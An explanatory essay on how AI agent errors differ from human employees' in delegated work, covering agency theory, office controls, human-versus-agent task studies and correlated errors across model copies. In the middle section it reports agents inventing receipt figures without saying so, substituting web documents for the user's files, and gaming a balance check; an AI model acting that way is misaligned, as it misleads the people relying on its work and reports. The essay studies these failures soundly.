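# How the errors of AI agents differ from those of human employees in delegated work

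## What do safeguards on delegated work assume about the person doing it?

Delegation means that one party does work on behalf of another. It is one of the oldest forms of social life, and Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, found elements of it in almost every contract, including the one between employer and employee. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over the work and bears the result. Economists and lawyers call the other party the agent. To avoid confusion with the "AI agents" that software companies now sell, "delegate" here means whoever does the work for the principal, human or AI.

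People who delegate work usually set up safeguards. They ask for reports, have a colleague check the result, cap what the delegate may spend, and pay more for good work than for bad. These safeguards developed for human delegates, and each helps only if people go wrong in certain ways. People had little reason to write those assumptions down while every delegate was a person, but they do now that software also does delegated work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) brings together the economic theory and the common law of delegation and asks how far both apply to software that acts for its users.

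### Hidden action and hidden information

A clerk who processes supplier invoices, for example, compares each amount with the purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived, enters the invoice in the ledger and releases the payment. The finance manager sees how many invoices the clerk cleared this week and hears from suppliers who are still waiting for their money, but doesn't see whether the clerk opened the delivery notes.

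Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, named this problem hidden action. It arises only when the principal cannot directly observe what the delegate does and the outcome depends partly on the delegate's action and partly on chance. Without chance, the manager could infer carelessness from the payments. But most invoices are already correct, so a clerk who checks nothing will have many weeks without a wrong payment, while a careful clerk will sometimes pay for goods that the warehouse wrongly recorded as received.

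Arrow's typical hidden action is effort, which raises the principal's chance of a good result without guaranteeing one. Shirking means giving less effort than agreed because it is a burden and nobody can see it. Economists have a formal model of how pay can counter shirking, and they usually call the whole problem "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where a fire policy weakens the owner's incentive to be careful with matches.

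Hidden information is a different problem, in which the manager may see exactly what the clerk did but lack the knowledge to judge it. For example, a clerk may notice that a supplier has begun to bill separately for freight that used to be included in the price, but pay anyway because the purchase order allows it. The manager can see the payment, but only the clerk knows the reason to question it. Delegates can also gain by withholding what they know. In Arrow's example, factories in a planned economy conceal how much they could produce because low targets are easier to meet. A clerk does the same on a smaller scale by saying that the month-end batch takes three days when it takes one and a half.

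Even before she is hired, a job applicant knows better than the employer whether she is careful. Economists call this adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes it as private information about the delegate's own type.

The theory built on these ideas assumes, as Arrow says openly, that both parties decide optimally within their constraints. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay that reviews the economic models with AI in mind, adds that they assume the delegate works for the pay, someone can enforce the contract, and the principal knows every action open to the delegate. The models also rarely assume that the delegate reasons better than the principal. The essay reports that an extensive search and inquiries to several contract theorists turned up only two papers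 that do.

Real employment ties pay to results less closely than the models do. A patient can hardly monitor a physician's diligence, yet, as Arrow observed, the physician's fee doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers. Instead, much of the safeguard is professional ethics, which physicians absorb during their education and which formal punishment and reputation reinforce. This safeguard also depends on people being able to take a code of conduct to heart and caring what their colleagues think of them.

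### Bad work without bad intent

A clerk who only wants to do the job well will still pay some invoices twice. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the American patient-safety report *To Err Is Human*, sets out the standard account of such failures, which comes from the psychologist James Reason. In his account, a person makes an error when a planned series of mental or physical actions fails to produce the intended result for reasons other than chance.

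A slip is a visible action that differs from what the person meant to do, such as a clerk typing 10,000 instead of 1,000. A lapse is also a failure to do what the person intended, but an onlooker couldn't see it. It is usually a failure of memory, as when the clerk sets an invoice aside until the delivery note arrives and then forgets it. In a mistake, the person does exactly what he planned, but the plan is wrong. For example, the clerk withholds an entire payment because he believes a credit note cancels the whole invoice, when it covers only one item. Some mistakes come from applying the wrong rule, and others from having to reason through a situation for which the person has no rule. These categories don't indicate how much harm an error does. A physician who chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg has made a slip, and it can kill the patient.

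Deliberate departures from the rules need a category of their own. The UK's Health and Safety Executive calls them violations and separates them from errors, which are unintentional. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applied that scheme to 55 chemical accidents in South Korea and attributed 41 of them to errors or violations. Violations include conduct that serves the delegate's own interest, from shirking to theft, but they can also be well meant, as when a clerk skips the delivery note so that a small supplier gets its money before the weekend.

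Shirking and honest mistakes call for different remedies. The threat of a penalty gives a shirking clerk a reason to open the delivery notes, but it does much less for a clerk who misread a digit while trying to get it right. *Why Do Errors Happen?* accepts punishment for deliberate wrongdoing but calls it a poor way to stop errors from recurring. It recommends changing the conditions that produce them, such as work schedules, training and equipment design.

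The principal often cannot tell from the outcome which sort of failure occurred. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The Green Book lists duplicate payments as improper payments and notes that an overpayment may be intentional or unintentional. All fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud. A second payment to the same supplier could result from a typing error, a forgotten entry, a misunderstanding, a lack of effort, or an arrangement with the supplier's bookkeeper.

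### What an AI agent is

The delegate at the invoice desk can now be an AI agent: a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. A language model takes in text and produces more text. Alone it cannot open a ledger or pay anyone. An ordinary program around it makes that possible, and the arrangement is simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. At the invoice desk the loop runs like this:

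1. The program sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of the work so far.
2. The model produces text. It may be a message to the user, or it may be a tool call, for example a request to look up a purchase order.
3. The program carries out the tool call and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or the loop reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

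The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The results matter because they are the agent's only contact with the facts of the case. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of coding agents, which can run the code they have just written and correct the errors that appear. Older office automation follows steps a programmer set in advance, whereas in an AI agent the model's output determines the next step. This suits jobs whose steps nobody can predict, but Anthropic warns that it also allows errors to compound. For example, if the agent misreads an order number in the second round, every later lookup may go to the wrong order.

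Reason defines an error relative to what the person intended, so his terms need some care when applied to AI agents. An observer can compare an agent's actions with the principal's instruction, or with a plan in the transcript, without settling whether a model intends anything.

The model keeps nothing of the task between calls except what the program sends it again. Its context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. A delivery note that the agent opened two hundred steps ago affects its work only if the note, or a summary of it, is still in the window. This also produces a form of hidden information. Rauba and colleagues point out that when one AI agent divides a job among several others, whatever each subordinate has read in its own window stays private unless its report passes it on.

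What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. A company can run many copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. The copies differ in the text they receive, and usually also in a random element in the choice of each word. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* notes in passing that an AI is easy to copy and run, while a human skill can only be passed from one brain to another by teaching. Ten copies of a model share the same training, unlike ten clerks who were educated separately, so the copies may fail on the same invoices. How often they do (their error correlation) has to be measured.

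Developers usually train a model in stages. They first train it to predict a vast amount of existing text. Later they give it tasks, and a grader scores its attempts. The grader may be an automatic test, another model or a person. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make output resembling the high-scoring attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model can do tasks such as processing a queue of invoices.

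The training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, even if the developers intended something else. Suppose the grader checks only that the ledger balances at the end. An attempt that tracks down a missing credit note and one that posts an unexplained adjustment for the exact difference both get full marks, so training reinforces both. Satisfying the stated instruction or measure while missing its purpose is called specification gaming, and it is also familiar to human clerks with a weekly target. But a clerk is promised a bonus for work still to be done, whereas the grader's score has had its effect before the AI agent sees its first real invoice, and the agent's weights normally stay fixed while it does the job.

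### The safeguards and their assumptions

GAO's Green Book, a convenient guide to the safeguards organisations use, sorts controls by timing. Preventive controls act before something goes wrong, and detective controls find the problem afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally cheaper. The Green Book explains fraud in psychological terms. Fraud tends to occur where someone has an incentive or is under pressure, weak controls give an opportunity, and the person can rationalise the act. Controls that make detection and prosecution more likely can also deter fraud.

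Elsewhere, the rules' assumptions about people are seldom written down, but we can find them by asking what would make a safeguard useless. A second signature, for instance, adds nothing if the second person always misses what the first one missed. The table applies this test to the safeguards most offices use.

| Safeguard | At the invoice desk | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports | The clerk tells the manager which invoices are done and which are outstanding | People know what they have done, and seldom lie outright about work that someone may look at |
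| Second reviewers | A colleague checks each payment before it goes out | Two people rarely overlook the same thing on the same item |
| Sampling audits | An auditor re-examines a small random share of the quarter's invoices | People who cannot tell which items an auditor will pick work much the same way on all of them |
| Separation of duties | One employee approves the invoice, another releases the money, a third keeps the ledger | Fraud then takes an accomplice, and accomplices are hard to find and risky to trust |
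| Pay and penalties | Good work earns a bonus; neglect brings a warning or dismissal | People want money and standing, find effort costly, and fear losing their job |
| References and probation | The company calls a former employer and watches the first months closely | Skill and character change slowly, so past conduct predicts later conduct |
| Approval limits | The clerk may pay small sums alone and needs a signature for large ones | People notice when they reach the edge of their authority, and stop there to ask |
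| Rest and rotation | The clerk takes breaks and holidays, and changes desks from time to time | Attention fades with long hours and monotony, and recovers with rest |

These assumptions have recognised exceptions. GAO concedes that separation of duties cannot prevent all abuse, because two or more employees may act together. Safety researchers acknowledge that honest errors can also get past safeguards. They picture an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Adding a slice helps because its holes are unlikely to line up with those in the others.

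Some safeguards also address only one of the two sources of bad work, while others address both. Rest does not stop a clerk from stealing, and a bonus does little to correct a clerk's misunderstanding of credit notes. A second reviewer catches slips and also discourages people from skipping the check. Rotation can also expose wrongdoing, since a clerk who is hiding something usually has to be at the desk to keep it hidden.

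Pay and penalties depend more than other safeguards on assumptions about what the delegate wants. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal who wants to use them on an AI agent must either understand what "motivates" the system or assume that it responds to incentives as a person would. Monitoring, according to the same paper, requires a system designed so that the principal can observe and understand what the agent is doing.

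## What goes wrong when people and AI agents do the same job?

To find out whether AI agents go wrong differently from people, researchers have to give both the same work and watch how each does it. Most tests of AI agents record only whether the result was right. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded the work itself. They describe their study as the first direct comparison of human and agent workers across several office skills.

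### Sixteen office tasks

The researchers used a US government database of occupations to pick five skills that many computer-based jobs share: data analysis, engineering, computation and administration, writing, and design. By their estimate, these skills affect 287 occupations and 71.9% of the daily tasks in them. They left out communication and decision-making, so the study covers producing documents and programs but not coordinating people. The 16 tasks include matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a quarterly financial report and designing a company's landing page.

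For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers who had relevant training and worked in the field, which gave 48 human work records. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI tools. Four AI agents also did every task, which gave another 64 records. Two were commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The other two were versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent program, one running on the model GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

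The raw records were hard to compare. An average human record had 981 actions, mostly clicks and keystrokes, while an average agent record had 34, because an agent can write a whole file in one action. The researchers therefore turned both kinds of record into workflows, in which each step has a goal stated in ordinary language:

1. A program compares consecutive screenshots and cuts the record where the picture changes sharply, for example when the worker moves from a browser to a spreadsheet.
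2. A language model joins neighbouring pieces that belong together, such as widening a column and putting its header in bold.
3. The model writes a goal for each piece and combines small goals into larger ones until it reaches the whole task.
4. To compare two workers, the model matches the steps of their workflows, and the researchers correct the matches by hand.

People and agents took much the same large steps, but they carried out those steps differently. About 75% of steps matched across all pairs of a person and an agent, and about 84% matched when the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. People used Excel, PowerPoint and design software, whereas the agents wrote programs for almost everything, even logos and slides.

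Automatic checks at several points in each task produced the scores below.

| Skill | People (%) | Average agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3 | 52.1 | 71.9 |
| Engineering | 91.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| Computation and administration | 71.5 | 49.3 | 67.4 |
| Writing | 94.4 | 64.6 | 91.7 |
| Design | 91.7 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| All tasks | 84.6 | 47.3 | 53.0 |

Wang and colleagues write that the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than those of people, though their table of scores shows gaps of 31.6 to 50.1 percentage points, depending on the agent. The figures for individual skills are less certain than the overall ones because writing and design had only two tasks each. People's scores were also far from perfect, and the best agent came close to them in computation and administration.

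On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less. The OpenHands costs don't include the wages of anyone who has to check the agent's work.

Checking an AI's work can take a lot of time. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower. The researchers attribute the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's output, and partly to less expert freelancers being more likely to hand over the whole task.

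### Invented receipts and substituted files

One task was to copy data from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. One agent opened the images but failed to extract the figures, then made up plausible numbers and exported them to Excel. Its written reasoning didn't mention the substitution, and the workflow step still described a script to extract data from the receipts. A clerk who can't read a receipt may leave the cell blank, which shows the manager where the problem is, whereas an invented number looks like any other entry.

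The agent had trouble with visual input, but its first attempt also failed at least partly because it had no orderly procedure. When the researchers gave it a human workflow for the same task, it went through the bills one at a time, collected the figures and got the spreadsheet right.

In another case, the user gave the agent companies' annual reports as PDFs and asked for a report based on them. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched the web for annual reports and used those instead. This was unlikely to do much harm because the documents were public. But an agent at the invoice desk that replaced an unreadable purchase order with the supplier's public price list would check the invoice against the wrong document.

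Wang and colleagues present these as cases and don't give a rate for either, though other experiments have measured how often agents falsely report work as done. Many of the agents' other errors would be familiar in any office. In data analysis, 37.5% of the agents' attempts contained calculation errors, often because the agent had misread the instructions, for example by grouping entries by date when not asked to. Another 12.5% got stuck looking for files.

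People also did useful things beyond their instructions. Two of the three freelancers who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent produced a page for laptops only. Freelancers also offered several versions of a logo and formatted their spreadsheets more carefully. The researchers think this comes from experience of what employers expect. A principal who is used to such help may not notice how much their instructions leave out until an AI agent follows them.

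### Newer agents on freelance projects

The agents in this comparison ran on models that are now more than a year old. The closest evidence for newer agents comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 real commissioned projects, most of them collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

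Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best result by July 2026, at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% that month. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise drafts.

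These percentages aren't comparable with the human scores in the table above. The benchmark uses the professional's finished work as the pass mark, so the human professionals pass every project automatically. Freelancers sometimes fail to meet the brief, but this benchmark doesn't measure how often.

In the 2025 tests, evaluators judged the work that clients would have received from the agents. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or unusable files in 17.6%. The failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had ordered 8 minutes, and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at or listening to it.

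The 2026 tests included a case similar to the receipts one. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. This single example shows that such substitutions still happen, but not whether they have become rarer.

Agents do much better on some shorter tasks. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, as evidence that models are near human level on certain writing, web search and administrative tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean an agent could do a whole job.

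### Are AI errors more scattered than human ones?

Managers can plan for errors that come in predictable places. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published on the blog Schneier on Security in January 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that AI errors are not predictable in this way. They write that people tend to make errors at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models, they claim, make errors that don't cluster around particular topics, and sound just as confident when they are wrong. In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats.

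The essay includes no measurements and acknowledges that people show some of the same strange behavior. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls.

Today's agents seem to fail more often at some kinds of work than at others, so the claim that AI errors do not cluster looks too strong. In the office study, the average agent scored 64.6% in writing and 25.0% in engineering. The freelance projects that agents completed in 2025 were mostly audio and image work, writing, and collecting data from the web. Errors also depend on how difficult the task is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general research questions. Every model became less accurate as the questions moved from simple lookups to problems that required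 several tools.

The same agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 165 GAIA questions five times, along with 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Where the provider allowed it, they switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Some variation remains even then, for instance from rounding differences in the computers that run the model.

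Their outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five of five attempts or fails in all five, because in both cases the manager knows what to expect. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Suppose two agents each process 60% of invoices correctly. The first always succeeds on the same 60% and fails on the rest, so a manager can learn which invoices to give to a clerk. The second has a 60% chance on every invoice, so a correct result today is little help in predicting whether it will process the same invoice correctly tomorrow. The agents are equally accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second, over many attempts, has a consistency of 0.04.

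All 15 models had low outcome consistency, and newer ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered the accuracy of several models, particularly on GAIA.

We don't know how much steadier people would be, because Rabanser and colleagues tested no people and the freelancers in the office study did not repeat their tasks. People's error rates also vary, and Schneier and Sanders note that they rise with fatigue and distraction.

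The claim about confidence is better supported, but it needs one important change. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a well-calibrated agent can still give no warning of a particular error. If it reports 80% confidence on each of 100 invoices and gets 80 right, its confidence is accurate on average, but the manager can't tell which 20 to check.

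Finding those 20 is possible only if an agent's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails, which the researchers call discrimination. Discrimination has not noticeably improved on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than earlier ones. It has generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but even there, accepting only the high-confidence results would hardly have raised accuracy for most models.

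### Why success on a hard task may not carry over to an easy one

A manager who sees a new clerk resolve a disputed account will assume that the clerk can also copy totals from receipts. That is usually safe to assume, because the clerk had to read many such documents to resolve the dispute. But an AI agent may have handled the dispute entirely as text, in which case its success doesn't show whether it can read a photograph of a receipt.

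Wang and colleagues attribute much of this unevenness to how easily a program can do the work. Cleaning a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows is tedious for a person but quick for an agent that writes a short script. No script is as dependable for reading scanned bills. One freelancer tried to automate that task, got poor results from text-recognition software and gave up. It was easier to read the bills by eye and type in the numbers, but the agents were bad at interpreting images.

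The freelance projects show the same pattern. The Center for AI Safety grouped them by how long the professional had taken, and the agents' pass rates did not fall as the projects got longer. If anything, they rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

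This evidence has limits. A long project is not necessarily a hard one, and within a single field, tasks that are harder for people are often harder for models too. Models do worse on longer coding tasks, for example, and more of them failed the harder GAIA questions. There is also no matching curve for people. Specialists did the freelance projects, and a jewellery designer who can model a ring may be just as unable to transcribe a song. These studies therefore do not prove that success on hard tasks is a weaker sign of success on easy ones for a model than for a person. They do show that the human sense of difficulty is a poor guide to an agent's abilities when the tasks are of different kinds. A manager who has tried an agent only on typed invoices still needs to test it on scanned ones, however simple they look.

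## Do copies of an AI agent fail together more than people do?

Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one of ten copies processing invoices is bad at reading scanned receipts, the other nine will be too. Ten human clerks also have weaknesses, but one may catch what another misses.

Delegates can fail together without being in contact. For example, if an American supplier dates an invoice 03/04, ten copies of an agent working separately might all read it as 3 April instead of 4 March because they share the same training. Ten clerks who took the same bookkeeping course could make the same mistake for much the same reason.

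In contagion, one delegate's error becomes another's input. For example, one copy enters a wrong account number in the supplier file, and the others send payments to it, though each might have found the right number on its own. In coordination, delegates communicate and divide up work towards a shared end, as when a clerk and a supplier's bookkeeper arrange for the same invoice to be paid twice. Keeping the copies apart prevents both, but isolated copies will still make the same errors, such as misreading the same date.

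### How many independent delegates is a group worth?

Suppose a manager asks several delegates to estimate the value of a damaged delivery and takes the average. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. If everyone makes the same error, the average is no better than a single estimate.

The error correlation, ρ, measures where a group lies between these extremes. When ρ is 0, one delegate's errors have no linear association with another's, and when ρ is 1, the delegates always fail together. The effective number expresses ρ as an equivalent number of independent delegates. To derive it, suppose there are N delegates, the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, and each delegate's errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter.

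1. The variance of the sum of the errors is N times σ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. This comes to Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).
2. Taking the average divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N². The average therefore has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.
3. The average of n independent delegates would have variance σ²/n.
4. The two variances are equal when n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). This n is the effective number.

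For ten copies with ρ = 0.68, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68 = 7.12, so the effective number is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. A hundred copies would raise it only to 1.46, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.47, however many copies are added.

The effective number measures protection against error, not the amount of work done. Ten copies that each process different invoices still process ten times as many as one copy. But if a manager gives all ten the same invoice to catch each other's errors, she gets less protection than two independent agents would give.

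### Fewer bad days, but worse ones

Correlation between delegates' errors doesn't change how many failures to expect. A company might have ten branches, each with its own delegate. Head office sends every branch the same notices about changes in suppliers' terms, and each delegate misreads one in ten. On average, one branch misreads each notice, whether or not the delegates tend to misread the same ones.

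The table shows how those failures are distributed. In the middle column, all ten branches share one outcome on 68% of notices and succeed or fail independently on the other 32%. This is the simplest arrangement that gives a correlation of 0.68.

| For each notice | Independent delegates | ρ = 0.68 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of branches that misread it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no branch misreads it | 35% | 72% | 90% |
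| Chance that some branches misread it, but not all | 65% | 21% | 0% |
| Chance that all ten misread it | 1 in 10 billion | 7% | 10% |

When delegates err independently, small errors are common but a company-wide failure practically never happens. Correlated delegates handle twice as many notices without an error at any branch, but about one notice in 15 goes wrong at all of them. If the company can absorb one branch's mistake but not ten, the correlated group is more dangerous, even though each delegate is just as accurate. An error at all ten branches is also harder to notice, because no branch differs from the others. Correlated errors also make a second review by another copy less effective.

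### Copies of the same model

The value of 0.68 comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four small open models several times each on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Errors in two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral, 0.68 for GLM-4, 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.59 for Llama.

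The researchers also had ten copies of Llama bet on the answers in a simulated market, where each copy saw the current price before it traded. The market's answer was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error. A market of forty copies also did no better than one copy. The ten copies were all right or all wrong much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

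Some of this correlation comes from training on preferences. After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers often train it to favour whichever of two answers people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Their explanation is that the training concentrates a model's output on a few favoured answers, so separate copies are more likely to give the same one.

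Choosing words more randomly lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but even at 0.54, ten copies are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. The researchers acknowledge that questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, since every model was trained on the same misconceptions.

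A much larger experiment on a different kind of question found even higher correlations. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its shared error on that question + the scatter of that one answer

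Averaging the copies' answers cancels only the scatter among them, so the errors they share remain. The shared fraction of the variance is ρ = A/(A + B), where A is the variance of the shared errors from question to question and B is the variance of the scatter. For the typical model, ρ was 0.91. Teams of thirty copies therefore had a median error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the copies' answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

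Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had hardly changed. A manager who saw only the final answers would find ten copies in close agreement and might take this as confirmation that they were right.

The copies shared an average error on each question, but once the researchers subtracted it, what remained of one copy's error was almost unrelated to what remained of another's. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, likewise found no detectable tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together when a model drew each answer independently. That tendency did appear when all questions in a run shared a random seed, which fixes the model's chance choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. Identical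 instructions may therefore give the copies another common cause of error, besides their shared weights.

Consistency lets a manager learn which invoices to give to a clerk, but it also makes extra copies of an agent useless as a check. In the earlier example, two agents each process 60% of invoices correctly. The first always succeeds on the same invoices, so its copies have a correlation of 1 and running it ten times is no better than running it once. The second has a 60% chance on every invoice, so its copies have a correlation of 0 and a majority vote among several would help.

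### Models from different companies

Using models from several developers instead of copies of one model helps, but less than a company might expect. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, the correlation fell from 0.68 within a model to 0.40 between models, so ten different models would count as about 2.2 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between models. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of its most accurate member.

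Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In data from a Stanford leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give one third. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

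These percentages show how often two models make the *same* error when both fail. They are not values of ρ, which also depends on how often both fail. Agreement was higher when two models came from the same developer, shared a design or were similar in size. It was also higher among more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

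Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants, with 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20% were rejected in error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is likely to be wrongly rejected at the next firm too.

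Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three commercial models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each gave the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed these correlations.

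For images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between families. It also finds, using a different calculation from the one above, that 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. This matters for the invoice desk because much of its work arrives as scans.

| Study | Type of work | Same model or family | Different models |
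|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing between two answers | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Spiro | Forecasts | not measured | 0.77 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because two of the studies correlate whether answers are right or wrong and the other two correlate the size and direction of errors. But in both studies that compare copies of one model with different models, the copies have the higher correlation.

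Comparing what models say in ordinary use is a poor guide for a buyer who wants models that fail differently. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the difference between models in two ways. One compared the meaning of the answers. The other used file compression. A program compressed two answers separately and then together, and the more space it saved by combining them, the more patterns of wording and arrangement they shared. The researchers adjusted this measure so that it didn't merely reflect how often each character appeared.

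They then checked which pairs of models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Difference in meaning alone did not predict shared errors. Pairs that differed more in their patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and ability. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar. This relationship is modest, so the company would still need to test two models on its own invoices.

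### People share blind spots too

People working separately do not fail independently either. Engineers had proposed protecting critical systems by having several programmers write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This depended on the programs failing on different inputs, an assumption John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a classic experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

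Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. They ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in reasoning, and some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. So a company also has to test whether people's errors are independent, even when the people have never met.

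Still, ten people usually offer more variety than one person asked ten times. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Vul and Pashler, who found that averaging repeated guesses from one person helps less than averaging guesses from different people. A team of copies is closer to one person guessing repeatedly. Fortuna and Bertalanič also cite Lorenz and colleagues, who found that people who saw each other's estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate. The copies did much the same after reading each other's answers.

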